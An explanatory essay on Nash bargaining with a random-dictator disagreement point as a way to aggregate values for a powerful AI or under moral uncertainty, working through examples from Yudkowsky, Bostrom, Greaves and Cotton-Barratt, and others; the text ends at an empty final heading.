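# Random dictatorship as the disagreement point for bargaining over AI values

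## Why does a bargain over AI values need a disagreement point?

Random dictatorship picks one member of a group by lottery and puts that member's favourite outcome into effect. In writing on artificial intelligence (AI) and on moral uncertainty, it appears mostly as a fallback from which to calculate a compromise. A computer would work out what each party could expect from the lottery, without running it, and then look for an outcome that is better for everyone. Whether this is a sensible starting point depends on what a calculated compromise is and why it needs a starting point.

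### A bargain that nobody strikes

Suppose engineers could build an AI far more capable than any person and make it pursue whatever aim they chose. They would have to choose one, and people want different things. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such an AI do what humanity would agree in wanting if people knew more and had thought for longer. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred gives him box B, since he would have asked for it had he known. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this reasoning to the whole species and to much harder questions. The AI would work from a model of each person's mind, and the programmers would get no larger say than anyone else.

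People might well go on disagreeing after all that thought. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later reference page on the proposal, says the AI should stay out of some disagreements, such as those over pizza toppings. But staying out doesn't resolve disagreements where one person's wish is about how everybody behaves, as with cruelty to animals. Yudkowsky did not want to settle such questions by simply counting people. In the 2004 paper, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The Arbital page points to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's moral parliament, an imagined assembly in which delegates of rival moral views bargain and then vote. Each delegate has limited influence and can use most of it on the issue it cares about most.

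Bargaining theory offers a formula that treats each person, or each value system, as a party with its own preferences and computes the agreement the parties would reach. No real negotiation takes place, and no party can walk out. A computer calculates the outcome from a description of what each party wants and what is possible. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) works through such a calculation for a related problem, in which one person is unsure which moral theory is correct. The parties are the moral theories, each weighted by the person's credence in it. The mathematics is the same when the parties are people.

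### Utility and the feasible set

The calculation needs numbers for how much the parties want each outcome, and these usually come from choices among lotteries. Suppose Ana wants the world's uninhabited land left wild and Ben wants it farmed. Let "all wild" have a utility of 100 for Ana and "all farmed" a utility of 0. To measure her utility for an even split, we find the probability p at which she is indifferent between getting the split for certain and a lottery that gives "all wild" with probability p and "all farmed" otherwise. If she is indifferent at p = 0.5, the split is worth 50 to her. If she is indifferent at p = 0.7, it is worth 70. We will assume that each party's utility for any division is the percentage of the land used as that party wishes, so an even split is worth 50 to each.

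Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, built his theory on utilities of this sort, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed a few years earlier. He noted that if u represents a person's preferences, so does au + b, for any positive a and any b. Ana's 0 and 100 could be replaced by 1,000 and 1,100 and still represent the same preferences. Both the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so we can't tell from the numbers whether Ana has more at stake than Ben. The bargaining calculation never compares stakes between people or between moral theories, which is part of its appeal to anyone who doubts that such comparisons make sense.

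However, only parties whose preferences among lotteries are consistent in certain ways have such a utility. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that some moral theories do not, including theories with circular preferences and theories that judge a gamble only by its worst possible result. They do not know how to include these theories in the bargain.

Each available outcome is a point on a graph with Ana's utility on one axis and Ben's on the other, and these points make up the feasible set. If the AI can bring about either X or Y, it can also toss a coin between them, which gives expected utilities halfway along the straight line from X to Y. Other odds give the other points on the line. The feasible set is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points. A fair bargain may itself be a lottery, since Nash allowed for an agreement to let chance decide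 who gains.

The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible outcomes from which no party can gain unless another loses. For Ana and Ben, it is the straight line on which their utilities add up to 100. Wasteful outcomes, such as the AI poisoning a fifth of the land and spoiling it for both, lie below the line. If someone invented a farming method that left the land nearly wild and was worth 70 to each of them, the frontier would bulge outwards to (70, 70). A coin toss between the two extremes, worth 50 to each, would then lie below it.

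### The Nash solution

Nash's rule selects the feasible outcome with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the two parties' utilities from the outcome, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities if they reach no agreement. The pair (d₁, d₂) is the disagreement point. Only outcomes that leave both parties at least as well off as this point are in the running. Nash derived the rule from four conditions, or axioms:

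- Pareto optimality: no other feasible outcome is better for both parties.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two parties would leave the problem unchanged, they gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: deleting options that the solution did not use does not change the solution.
- Scale invariance: a new zero or unit for someone's utility does not change the outcome.

The proof starts by choosing the zeros and units of the two utility scales so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the feasible outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that point and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1). All feasible points therefore fit inside a large enough square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along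 the line where the utilities add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would make (1, 1) the solution. Removing the points that aren't feasible leaves (1, 1) available, so by the independence axiom it is still the solution.

The parties need not count equally. A party might stand for a million people, or for a moral theory in which someone has 75 per cent credence. The weighted Nash solution maximises

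(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂

and so gives up symmetry while keeping the other three axioms. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), equal weights give Ana and Ben 50 each, while weights of ¾ and ¼ give them 75 and 25. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out a useful property of the exponents: since they add, replacing one party by two identical parties that share its weight makes no difference. Nobody can gain influence by splitting into factions that want the same thing.

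### Moving only the disagreement point

The product of utilities is meaningful only if d₁ and d₂ are subtracted first, because the zero on each utility scale is arbitrary. Without the subtraction, the product u₁ × u₂ on the 0-to-100 scales is largest at an even split. If Ana's scale ran from 1,000 to 1,100 instead, her preferences would be the same, but the product would be largest when Ben gets all the land. With the subtraction, the added 1,000 appears in both u₁ and d₁ and cancels. Changing a scale's unit multiplies every product by the same constant, so it doesn't affect which is largest.

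The disagreement point also has a large effect on who gets what. Suppose Ana, Ben, the land and the equal weights stay the same, but without an agreement 40 per cent of the land stays wild and the rest goes to ruin. The disagreement point is now (40, 0). An even split gives Ana a gain of 10 and Ben a gain of 50, a product of 500. A split of 70 for Ana and 30 for Ben gives each a gain of 30, and the product is 900, the highest available. Ana gets 20 points more than before, although the preferences and the available options have not changed. The Nash solution favours her because, at an even split, she would lose much less than Ben if the agreement broke down. If the disagreement point is (0, 40) instead, the shares reverse. If it is (40, 40), they return to 50 each, because on a straight frontier like this one, with equal weights, the shares depend only on the gap between the two fallbacks.

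Even a large weight does not protect a party whose fallback is bad enough. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a condition under which a moral theory with very little credence gets its favourite option outright. Suppose Ana has a weight of 99 per cent and Ben has 1 per cent. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), Ana takes 99 of the 100 points. But if her disagreement payoff is more than 9,900 points below losing all the wild land, while Ben's stays at 0, the solution gives Ben everything. The numbers are extreme, but Ben made no threat and did nothing else to earn this result, which comes only from someone choosing a different d₁.

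### Why the point is a choice

When an employer bargains with a trade union, one of Nash's own examples, failed talks may lead to a strike, and an economist could try to estimate what each side would lose. In standard theory, as Esteban and Sakovics put it, the disagreement point is meant to be the outcome of whatever wasteful struggle follows a failure to agree. Even here, economists have to choose the disagreement point with care. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compared negotiators who settle because delay leaves them worse off with negotiators who settle because talks might collapse. Both models lead towards the Nash solution, provided that the modeller's measure of utility and disagreement point suit the reason for settling.

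The facts don't always settle what would happen if bargaining failed. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, imagines two roommates in the only available flat in town who are trying to agree on rules for cleaning, music and guests. If they fail, they still have to live together, and they will fall into some stable pattern of behaviour. Nobody can predict which one, so it is unclear what either roommate would lose by not agreeing.

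In one respect, a computed bargain over an AI's values suits Nash's theory better than real negotiations do, because a programmer can stipulate that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes, as Nash assumed. But there is no actual negotiation that could break down. The program always returns the outcome with the largest product of the bargainers' gains over the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise the same problem for moral theories, which bargain only metaphorically, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they did not agree. They therefore treat the disagreement point as part of the design and judge a proposed point by whether the resulting theory gives acceptable answers.

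Vartiainen finds a similar gap in the literature on arbitration, where an impartial arbitrator imposes the bargaining solution. The choice of disagreement point is central there because the solutions are so sensitive to it, yet writers typically do not explain why their chosen point is what should happen if no one agrees. Vartiainen also cites a proof by Conley, McLean and Wilkie that no rule meets the standard axioms without some such reference point. His own remedy, for two parties, is to choose the solution and the reference point together from the feasible set, so that the product of the differences between them is as large as possible. For Ana and Ben, the reference point is then the ruin of all the land, and the solution is an even split. But this brings the worst things an AI could do back into the calculation, so Ana can lose land because of an outcome that she dreads and that nobody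 would ever pick.

The worst-outcomes point, the first of three candidates that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider, has a similar problem. This point, which they also call the "anti-utopia" point, gives each party its lowest utility among the options considered, so it depends on which options are included. In one of their examples, a grant-maker is undecided between a utilitarianism that counts all animals and one that counts only humans. The utilities of the four applications, with the all-animals theory first, are 10 and 10 for cash transfers to the poor, 20 and 0 for leaflets promoting veganism, 15 and 9 for eradicating a disease, and −50 and 0 for cruel and rather aimless experiments on rats. If only options on the Pareto frontier count, the worst-outcomes point is (10, 0), and with equal credence in the two theories the Nash solution funds the disease eradication. If all four count,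 the point drops to (−50, 0) and the Nash solution funds the cash transfers. Including the rat experiments, which were never a serious contender, therefore hurts the one theory that objects to them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take cases like this as a reason to consider only options on the frontier.

A disagreement point fixed from outside the bargain avoids that problem because it does not depend on the list of options. They suggest "doing nothing", or doing whatever is best apart from moral considerations. For an AI, "doing nothing" might mean the world as it would go with the machine switched off. That refers to something real, but it carries over whatever advantages people have in that world. If 40 per cent of the land would stay wild anyway and the rest would go to ruin, Ana starts at 40 and ends with 70.

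The remaining candidate is the random-dictator point. A lottery picks one party, with probability equal to its weight, and selects that party's favourite outcome. Each party's disagreement payoff is its expected utility from this lottery. Calculating it requires no forecast of a world without the AI, and outcomes that are nobody's favourite do not affect it.

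## Where did the random-dictator baseline come from, and how is it defined?

The lottery began as a device for one person who can't decide which moral theory is true. In a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) asked how such a person should act. Suppose she is torn between total utilitarianism, which maximizes total happiness, and average utilitarianism, which maximizes average happiness. She could have a child who would be happy, but less happy than the people already alive. In Bostrom's numbers, an act like this might add 5 units to total happiness and take 2 off the average. It is unclear how she should weigh the 5 against the 2, and theories based on duties or virtues may not assign numbers at all.

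### Delegates who expect a lottery

Bostrom, working with the philosopher Toby Ord, proposed that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right could decide what to do by using a moral parliament. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the probability she assigns it, and she does whatever they decide after bargaining and voting. In Bostrom's example, someone assigns egoism a probability of 90 per cent and total utilitarianism 10 per cent. She would live mostly selfishly, but she might give some of her income to research on risks to humanity's survival, because the utilitarian delegates care about that research so much that they would give up their say on other matters to get it.

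Under majority voting, 90 delegates out of 100 can pass whatever they like and have no reason to trade with the other ten. Bostrom and Ord therefore had the delegates falsely believe that the parliament would decide by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. The 90 egoists then have a reason to bargain for the ten utilitarian votes, which would raise their chance of getting their way on an issue from 90 per cent to 100. The parliament actually holds no lottery and takes the option with the most votes.

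For example, suppose Ana and Ben disagree about whether to keep uninhabited land wild or farm it. Ana has 51 delegates and Ben has 49, and someone has invented the farming method worth 70 to each of them. Under majority rule, Ana's delegates can get her 100, so they will ignore the new method. If the delegates believe the lottery will decide the vote, Ana's expect only 51 for her and Ben's expect 49 for him. Both sides prefer 70, so they all vote for the new method, and it wins whether the votes are counted by majority or by lottery.

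Bostrom offered the parliament as a kind of metaphor that was probably not exactly right. He listed some of the gaps in a follow-up comment, which is reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong in which readers tried to make the model precise. He wanted to forbid the delegates from blackmailing each other but had not fully worked out what that would rule out. He also had not said who sets the agenda.

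### Proportional chances voting

Newberry and Ord (2021) first formalized the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* and traced it to a suggestion Bostrom made in 2006. They prefer a voting rule called proportional chances voting. The delegates first negotiate, and can trade votes across motions, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote per motion, and an option's chance of winning is its share of the votes.

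They give two reasons for the rule. One is that it prevents a tyranny of the majority. With ordinary voting, a group that has more than half the votes is in effect a dictator, whereas under proportional chances any option with some support has some chance of winning. The other is that it encourages compromise. Every vote for an option you dread makes it more likely to win, so even a large majority has reason to ask what a small minority would accept instead.

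In their running example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry for dinner. She has 40 per cent credence in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30 per cent credence in a version that also counts pigs but not clams, which favours the linguine, 10 per cent in one that counts all animals, which favours the lentils, and 20 per cent in an absolute rule against eating pork. In a parliament of 100, the pie starts with 40 votes and could well win a simple vote. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the lentils instead, because 60 delegates want to keep the pie out of the lottery, ten of those also want to keep the clams out, and nobody strongly objects to lentils. This is an informal judgement, since the example doesn't specify how much is at stake under each theory.

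If a parliament held the lottery, an option that almost everyone rejected would sometimes win, and Newberry and Ord concede that the rule looks less attractive once that has happened. They therefore keep Bostrom's trick, in which the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Members of a real parliament would eventually realize that no lottery takes place, but Newberry and Ord reply that imaginary delegates know only what we stipulate.

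In a footnote, they explain why they avoid the name "Random Dictator". The mathematics is similar, because one way to give options proportional chances is to draw a ballot at random. The name suggests that a single voter gets their way entirely, but after a round of bargaining, the drawn ballot may name a compromise that is nobody's first choice.

If the bargaining fails, the voting procedure in the footnote reduces to random dictatorship. A delegate's ballot matters only if it is drawn from the box, and then it settles the question, so a delegate who has made no deal does best to write down their favourite option. If nobody has made a deal, each theory's favourite wins with a probability equal to that theory's share of the delegates.

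### When the delegates are wrong about the count

Misinforming the delegates can lead to a bad outcome, as a commenter called Harras pointed out under Bostrom's post. Suppose eight theories have 11 per cent credence each and a ninth has 12 per cent. The eight have different favourites but care little about the differences, and they all think the ninth theory's favourite, X, would be terrible. If the delegates believe in the lottery, the eight groups have no reason to unite behind one option, because moving votes among their favourites leaves the chance of X at 12 per cent. So they vote separately and get 11 votes each, and X wins with 12. Delegates who knew the real rule could have prevented this by having any two of the eight groups vote for the same option.

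The replies in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* mostly propose other ways of counting votes. One is to vote on only two options at a time, so X loses every contest by 88 to 12. Another is approval voting, where delegates can support as many options as they like. A third is to eliminate options in rounds, with delegates who forget the earlier rounds. Newberry and Ord discuss a well-known defect of pairwise votes. If three equally probable theories rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

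The trick also fails in a simpler case, which no change in the counting would fix. Without the new farming method, Ana can gain only what Ben loses. Ana has 51 delegates and Ben has 49, so the lottery is worth 51 to Ana and 49 to Ben. Dividing the land in those proportions is worth the same to each of them, so the delegates have nothing to gain from a deal. If they don't make one, Ana wins the count and gets all the land, even though Bostrom's lottery was meant to stop a bare majority from taking everything. A commenter in the thread noticed that, in general, a minority can never get its way on a question with no middle option, although its delegates think they have a chance.

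### From parliament to disagreement point

These problems arise from voting, which a bargaining formula doesn't need. One participant in the LessWrong thread suggested the Nash solution, but thought that it required utilities for the delegates and lacked a natural disagreement point. Another replied that the outcome if nobody trades was a fairly natural one. That outcome is a lottery over the theories' top options, weighted by credence. The first participant raised two alternatives, the worst outcome for each theory and the life of a typical person, who is kind to family, tells white lies, cheats a little on taxes and doesn't murder anyone. The second answered that any other choice was hard to justify because Bostrom's description already specified what happens without trade.

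That argument is weaker than it looks, because the lottery is only what Bostrom's delegates believe will happen without trade. In fact, the largest group wins. If that were the disagreement point, Ana with her 51 delegates would start at 100 and Ben at 0, and they would stay there because Ana would accept nothing less than 100. So the random-dictator point comes from a false belief that Bostrom gave the delegates to make them negotiate. It may still be a good disagreement point, but its presence in the parliament isn't enough to justify it.

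Greaves and Cotton-Barratt turned the suggestion into a definition. In their 2019 draft, they kept the bargaining but dropped the voting, and credited Cotton-Barratt with the idea of applying the Nash solution to moral uncertainty. They became more favourable to bargaining overall as the paper developed. The main rival is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, the average of the scores each theory gives an option, weighted by credence. In the abstract of a 2023 working paper, they still tentatively ranked this rival above bargaining. In the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they called it an open question whether bargaining is better or worse than one version of the rival.

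Yudkowsky applied the parliament to a different problem on the Arbital page about CEV. There the delegates represent people, so a group's weight is its share of the population. He used the comparison to reassure minorities, arguing that a vegan should not need to seize control of the algorithm to protect animals, because few people would gain much from hurting them. That passage doesn't mention a lottery, but a later forum post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, treats the page as specifying a "Parliamentarian" CEV. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note rejecting random dictatorship as a baseline because a hostile minority could exploit it.

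Random dictatorship can therefore mean three different things, and an objection to one need not apply to the others. First, a developer could hold the draw and hand the AI to the winner, and everyone else would have to live under the winner's values. The worry about a widely shunned winner applies to this case. Second, delegates could expect a draw that never takes place. Harras's objection applies only to this case. Third, a programmer could calculate what each party would expect from a draw and measure gains from there. This requires no deception and puts no single party in control, but the programmer has to explain why a draw that no one will hold, or even expects, should affect who gets what. The third version can still require a real draw, because if no available outcome is better for everyone than the lottery, the Nash solution is worth exactly as much to each party as the lottery is,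 and holding the draw may be the only way to achieve that.

### The formula

Let pᵢ be the weight of party i, with the weights adding up to 1, and let xᵢ be party i's favourite feasible outcome. The disagreement payoff of party j is

dⱼ = p₁uⱼ(x₁) + p₂uⱼ(x₂) + … + pₙuⱼ(xₙ)

where uⱼ is party j's utility. Party j thus evaluates every party's favourite outcome, including its own, and averages the results according to each party's chance of winning.

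Suppose Cleo joins Ana and Ben and wants the land for grazing. Each has a one-in-three chance of being picked to decide how the land is used. Each party's utilities run from 0 for its least preferred of the three uses to 100 for its favourite.

| Party | All wild | All farmed | All grazed | Disagreement payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Ben | 0 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Cleo | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

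The three have equal weights, but the lottery gives Ben an expected payoff 60 per cent of the way from his worst outcome to his best, and Ana only 40 per cent, because Cleo's victory is acceptable to Ben but not to Ana. Parties with equal chances of winning can therefore have different disagreement payoffs, since each party's payoff also depends on what the others would do if they won.

The formula fits the Nash solution well in two respects. First, because the weights add up to 1, changing the zero and unit of Ana's utility scale changes her disagreement payoff in the same way, so the choice of scale still doesn't affect the solution. Second, the random-dictator point is always feasible because the feasible set includes lotteries, so there is at least one outcome that every party finds as good as disagreement. By contrast, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the worst-outcomes point may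 not correspond to anything the AI could bring about.

It is less clear whether a party's weight should count once or twice. The weighted Nash solution uses it as an exponent, and the random-dictator point uses it again as a probability. An example in the LessWrong thread has two theories, weighted by credences of 90 and 10 per cent. The feasible utilities fill a quarter circle of radius 1, so the theories' favourites are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the random-dictator point is (0.9, 0.1). If the weights affect only the lottery and the exponents are equal, the Nash solution is about (0.96, 0.29). If they affect only the exponents and the disagreement point is (0, 0), it is about (0.95, 0.32). With the weights in both places, it is about (0.99, 0.16), which gives the smaller theory roughly half as much as in either of the other cases. The commenter who devised the example gave (0.98, 0.16) for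 the version with weights only in the exponents, but this seems to be a mistake, since it is almost exactly the result of using the weights twice.

Counting the weights twice, in the draw and in the exponents, follows from treating individuals equally, though it can look like a mistake. Suppose ten people each have a one-in-ten chance of winning the draw, and each contributes one gain to the product. If nine of them want the same thing, they have a 90 per cent chance between them of winning the draw, and multiplying their identical gains gives an exponent of nine. Another participant, who had at first argued for equal exponents, switched to unequal ones for this reason. The case is less clear for moral theories, since a theory with 90 per cent credence isn't literally nine delegates.

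Proportional weights can also determine shares instead of chances. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) base a bargaining approach on the intuition that an option should get support in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend it. They point out that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. For Ana, a quarter of the land is worth the same as a one-in-four chance of all of it, but that is because we made her utility linear in the amount of land.

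### No favourite, or too many

The formula assumes that every party has a favourite outcome. Someone who thinks that each additional happy life makes the world better, without limit, has no favourite if the AI could always add another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt exclude such cases by requiring that the available utilities be bounded, but a party with bounded utilities can still lack a favourite. If its utilities from larger and larger projects are ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, they never exceed 1, but no project is best.

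We could use the limit, 1, as that party's own payoff. However, the formula also requires everyone else's utility from the party's favourite outcome, which doesn't exist. (The worst-outcomes point avoids this problem because it uses only each party's own lower limit.) We could let the party choose any outcome very close to the limit, but there might be many of these, and the other parties might do well in some and terribly in others.

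The same difficulty arises when a party has several favourites. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say in a footnote that the random-dictator point is well defined only if, whenever a theory ranks several options joint first, all the other theories are indifferent between those options. They leave open whether the definition can cover the remaining cases.

Such ties are easy to find. In Kira's dinner, linguine and lentils satisfy the rule against pork equally well. A dish scores 1 for each theory that permits it and 0 for each theory that doesn't. If the delegates for the rule would choose linguine, the disagreement payoffs are 0.5 for the theory that counts pigs but not clams and 0.1 for the theory that counts all animals. If they would choose lentils, both payoffs are 0.3.

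When the dictator likes several outcomes equally, how the tie is broken can decide the whole bargain. Suppose A and B, who have equal weights, must share ten units of a resource. A only cares about getting one unit, so its utility is 1 if it gets one and 0 otherwise. B wants as much as possible, and its utility is a tenth of the number of units it gets. If B wins the draw, it takes all ten. If A wins, it takes one unit and is indifferent between the other nine going to waste and going to B.

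Suppose first that A, if it won, would let the other nine units go to waste. Each party then gets 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so the random-dictator point is (0.5, 0.5). Giving A its unit and B the rest yields (1, 0.9), so the gains are 0.5 and 0.4 and their product is 0.20. No other outcome has a larger product, so the Nash solution gives A its unit for certain. If A got its unit with a probability of only 90 per cent, for example, the product would be about 0.16.

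Now suppose that A would leave the nine units to B if it won the draw. B then gets 0.9 if it loses and 1 if it wins, so the random-dictator point is (0.5, 0.95). This point is already on the Pareto frontier, because the only way to improve A's chance of getting its unit is to take something from B. The Nash solution is therefore the same point, and A has only a 50% chance of getting its unit. A wants the same thing as before and is no less entitled to it, but it does worse because we assumed that it would not waste units B could use.

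The Nash solution gives A its unit for certain if a winning A would leave B no more than seven of the nine spare units and waste the rest. A's chance then drops abruptly, to 75 per cent at eight units and 50 per cent at nine.

The obvious rules for breaking ties have drawbacks. If winners leave as much as possible to the others, parties with modest needs do badly. If they leave as little as possible, the calculation assumes waste that nobody wants. Choosing at random among a party's favourites would give A its unit in this example, but in general the result depends on how we list the options and which of them we treat as equally likely.

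This problem largely remains even if exact ties are rare. If A slightly wanted more units, it would most prefer to take all ten, and the random-dictator point would be (0.5, 0.5), whereas a slight wish for B to do well would put the point very close to (0.5, 0.95). Preferences like A's could be common, because a very capable AI might control far more resources than many people could use. The AI would then have to estimate feelings that people barely have, and an otherwise negligible error could halve someone's chance of getting the one thing they need.

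## What does Nash bargaining choose from this starting point?

Every party already expects something from the lottery, so the Nash solution can only share out improvements on it. Sometimes there aren't any.

### Pure conflict

Suppose for now that Ana and Ben can only divide the land, and that Ana's weight is 75 per cent. The lottery is then worth 75 to her and 25 to him. These add up to 100, so the random-dictator point is on the Pareto frontier, and anything better for Ana is worse for Ben. The Nash solution cannot leave either of them below the disagreement point, so it must be (75, 25), the same as their expected values from the lottery.

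Adding more people doesn't help if they fall into two opposed camps. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017) proves that, for any number of people whose favourite outcomes lie at one end or the other of a line, Nash bargaining returns the disagreement outcome if it is any point on that line. Random dictatorship therefore has no special merit here. In a pure conflict, Nash bargaining returns whatever starting point on the frontier the programmer chooses, so that choice determines who gets what.

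Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reach the same division from a different baseline. Their Proposition 1 concerns two theories, two options and the worst-outcomes point, which for Ana and Ben is (0, 0). If x is Ana's utility, the weighted product is

x^¾ × (100 − x)^¼

Moving along the frontier in Ana's favour raises the first factor and lowers the second. The product is largest where the two proportional changes cancel, which happens when ¾ ÷ x = ¼ ÷ (100 − x), so x = 75. With any other weight p, Ana gets 100p, which is what the lottery would give her. The exponents produce this result from the worst-outcomes point, and the probabilities in the draw produce it from the random-dictator point. Because both baselines give the same split in a pure conflict, such a case can't help anyone choose between them.

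If the disagreement point is far enough below every available option for one party, the Nash solution can give everything to a rival with a weight of 1 per cent. This counts against some other disagreement points, but it can't happen from the random-dictator point. With weights of 99 and 1 per cent, Ana starts at 99 and Ben at 1, and the Nash solution leaves them there.

The result is harder to accept when nothing can be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless you push a man called George in front of it. You have 10 per cent credence in a theory that tells you to push him and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. Any gain for one theory is a loss for the other, so the bargain is a lottery with a 10 per cent chance that you kill George. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They also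 offer a version in which you do whatever the lottery would most probably select, so you don't push George. But if the credences were 51 and 49 per cent, that version would follow the theory with 51 per cent every time, as Bostrom's parliament does.

### Splitting the pot or tossing a coin

A Nash solution of (75, 25) is a pair of expected utilities. The AI could deliver it by leaving three quarters of the land wild, or by holding the draw and giving the winner everything. Because both utilities are linear in the amount of land, the formula ranks the two equally.

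Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this counts against Nash bargaining. In their example, James has a fixed sum to give away and is torn between a theory that favours fighting poverty and one that favours helping animals. On each theory, every extra dollar spent on its preferred cause does as much good as the last. Many people in his position feel strongly drawn to splitting the money. Maximising expected choiceworthiness can't explain this, because when value is linear it gives the whole sum to one cause unless the two tie. Nash bargaining from the worst-outcomes point seems to do better. If James has 60 per cent credence in the first theory, it recommends giving 60 per cent of the money to poverty. However, it rates this split as no better than tossing a weighted coin that gives poverty all the money with a probability of 60 per cent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want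 to split the money would be just as happy to toss the coin.

The indifference comes from the order of two steps in the calculation. Maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising

p₁ log(expected gain of party 1) + p₂ log(expected gain of party 2)

The logarithm rises more and more slowly, so extra gains count for less when they go to a party already well ahead of its disagreement payoff. The formula therefore favours spreading gains across parties. But it averages over chance events before taking the logarithm, so how risky the outcome is for any one party does not affect the result.

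Suppose two states of the world are equally likely. Option A gives the two theories 2 and 1 in the first state and 1 and 2 in the second, so each theory's expected value is 1.5. Option B gives them 2 and 1 in both states. With equal weights and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the weighted products are 1.5 for A and about 1.41 for B. (The paper gives 0.58 and 0.5, which are the base-2 logarithms of these.) The formula ranks A higher, even though in each state one theory gets 2 and the other gets 1, just as under B. By the same reasoning, a gamble that could end very well or very badly according to every theory ranks equal to a safe action with the same expected value.

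The rule also breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory. With equal credences, giving all the money to poverty and giving it all to animals are equally good because both have a product of zero, but a coin toss between them is better than either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't treat this as an objection in itself, because any rule that really differs from maximising expected choiceworthiness must violate one of the axioms.

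The complaint about coins seems weaker for a bargain among people than for one inside James's head. James wants to split the money although doing so makes no difference under either of his theories, so it makes sense to ask what he is responding to. If Ana's utility really is linear, she doesn't mind whether she gets half the land or a 50% chance of all of it. If she does mind, her utility is curved, and the calculation should use the curve. Someone outside the bargain might still object to settling the future by a coin toss, and a programmer could meet this objection by choosing the sure division whenever the formula rates the two equally. This would leave no party worse off, though it wouldn't help George.

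Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention, in defence of the coin, that if thousands of donors each tossed one, the law of large numbers would produce a split across the whole population anyway. This defence doesn't apply to a single AI that settles the matter once.

### A compromise that beats the draw

When the new farming method, worth 70 to each of them, is available again, Nash bargaining chooses to use it on all the land. Apart from the scale, this is an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, with options worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). With equal weights, the random-dictator point is (50, 50), so using the new method everywhere gives each party a gain of 20, and the product of the gains is 400. If the AI left a tenth of the land wild and used the new method on the rest, Ana would get 73 and Ben 63. Their gains would be 23 and 13, and the product 299. Using that tenth for Ben's preferred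 option instead would also give 299.

The compromise would have won even if it had been worth only 51 to each party, because it would still have beaten the coin toss for both, and any move towards Ana's or Ben's favourite would still have lowered the product. When the weights are equal and the problem is symmetric, as here, a compromise wins if it improves on the coin toss at all.

The parties accept it because they don't know who would win. If Ana had already won the draw, she would have 100 and no reason to settle for 70. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore let the representatives of their moral theories make contracts before the draw. Economists have used a similar threat for bargainers who lack a fixed fallback. In Soileau's *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008), if two people fail to agree, a fair draw selects one of them to pick the outcome, subject to a restriction.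 This is very close to the random-dictator baseline with equal weights.

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a case where the compromise is nobody's first choice. A mine is flooding, with ten giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. Blocking a shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the rest, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and 12 canaries. You are equally torn between a view of the philosopher Peter Singer, on which all the animals count the same, and a view of Shelly Kagan, on which a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe. Blocking the giraffes' shaft is worth 10 on both views, while blocking the canaries' shaft is worth 20 on Singer's view and 5 on Kagan's. A coin toss between the two views' favourite options is therefore worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's.

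The paper's table scores blocking neither shaft at 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's, although the numbers of survivors would give 18 and 9. With either pair of scores, blocking neither shaft beats the coin toss on both views and is the Nash solution.

Parties with opposite aims can still gain from a bargain. In another of their cases, Jane has equal credence in a theory on which more births are better and one on which fewer are better. Under each theory, the best charity scores 10, the other theory's best charity scores −10, and malaria nets score 3. A random draw between the two charities has an expected value of 0 under each theory. Splitting the money between them also has a value of 0, because their effects cancel out. From either starting point, the Nash solution spends everything on nets, although nets are far from the best use of the money under either theory.

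### Weights that count twice

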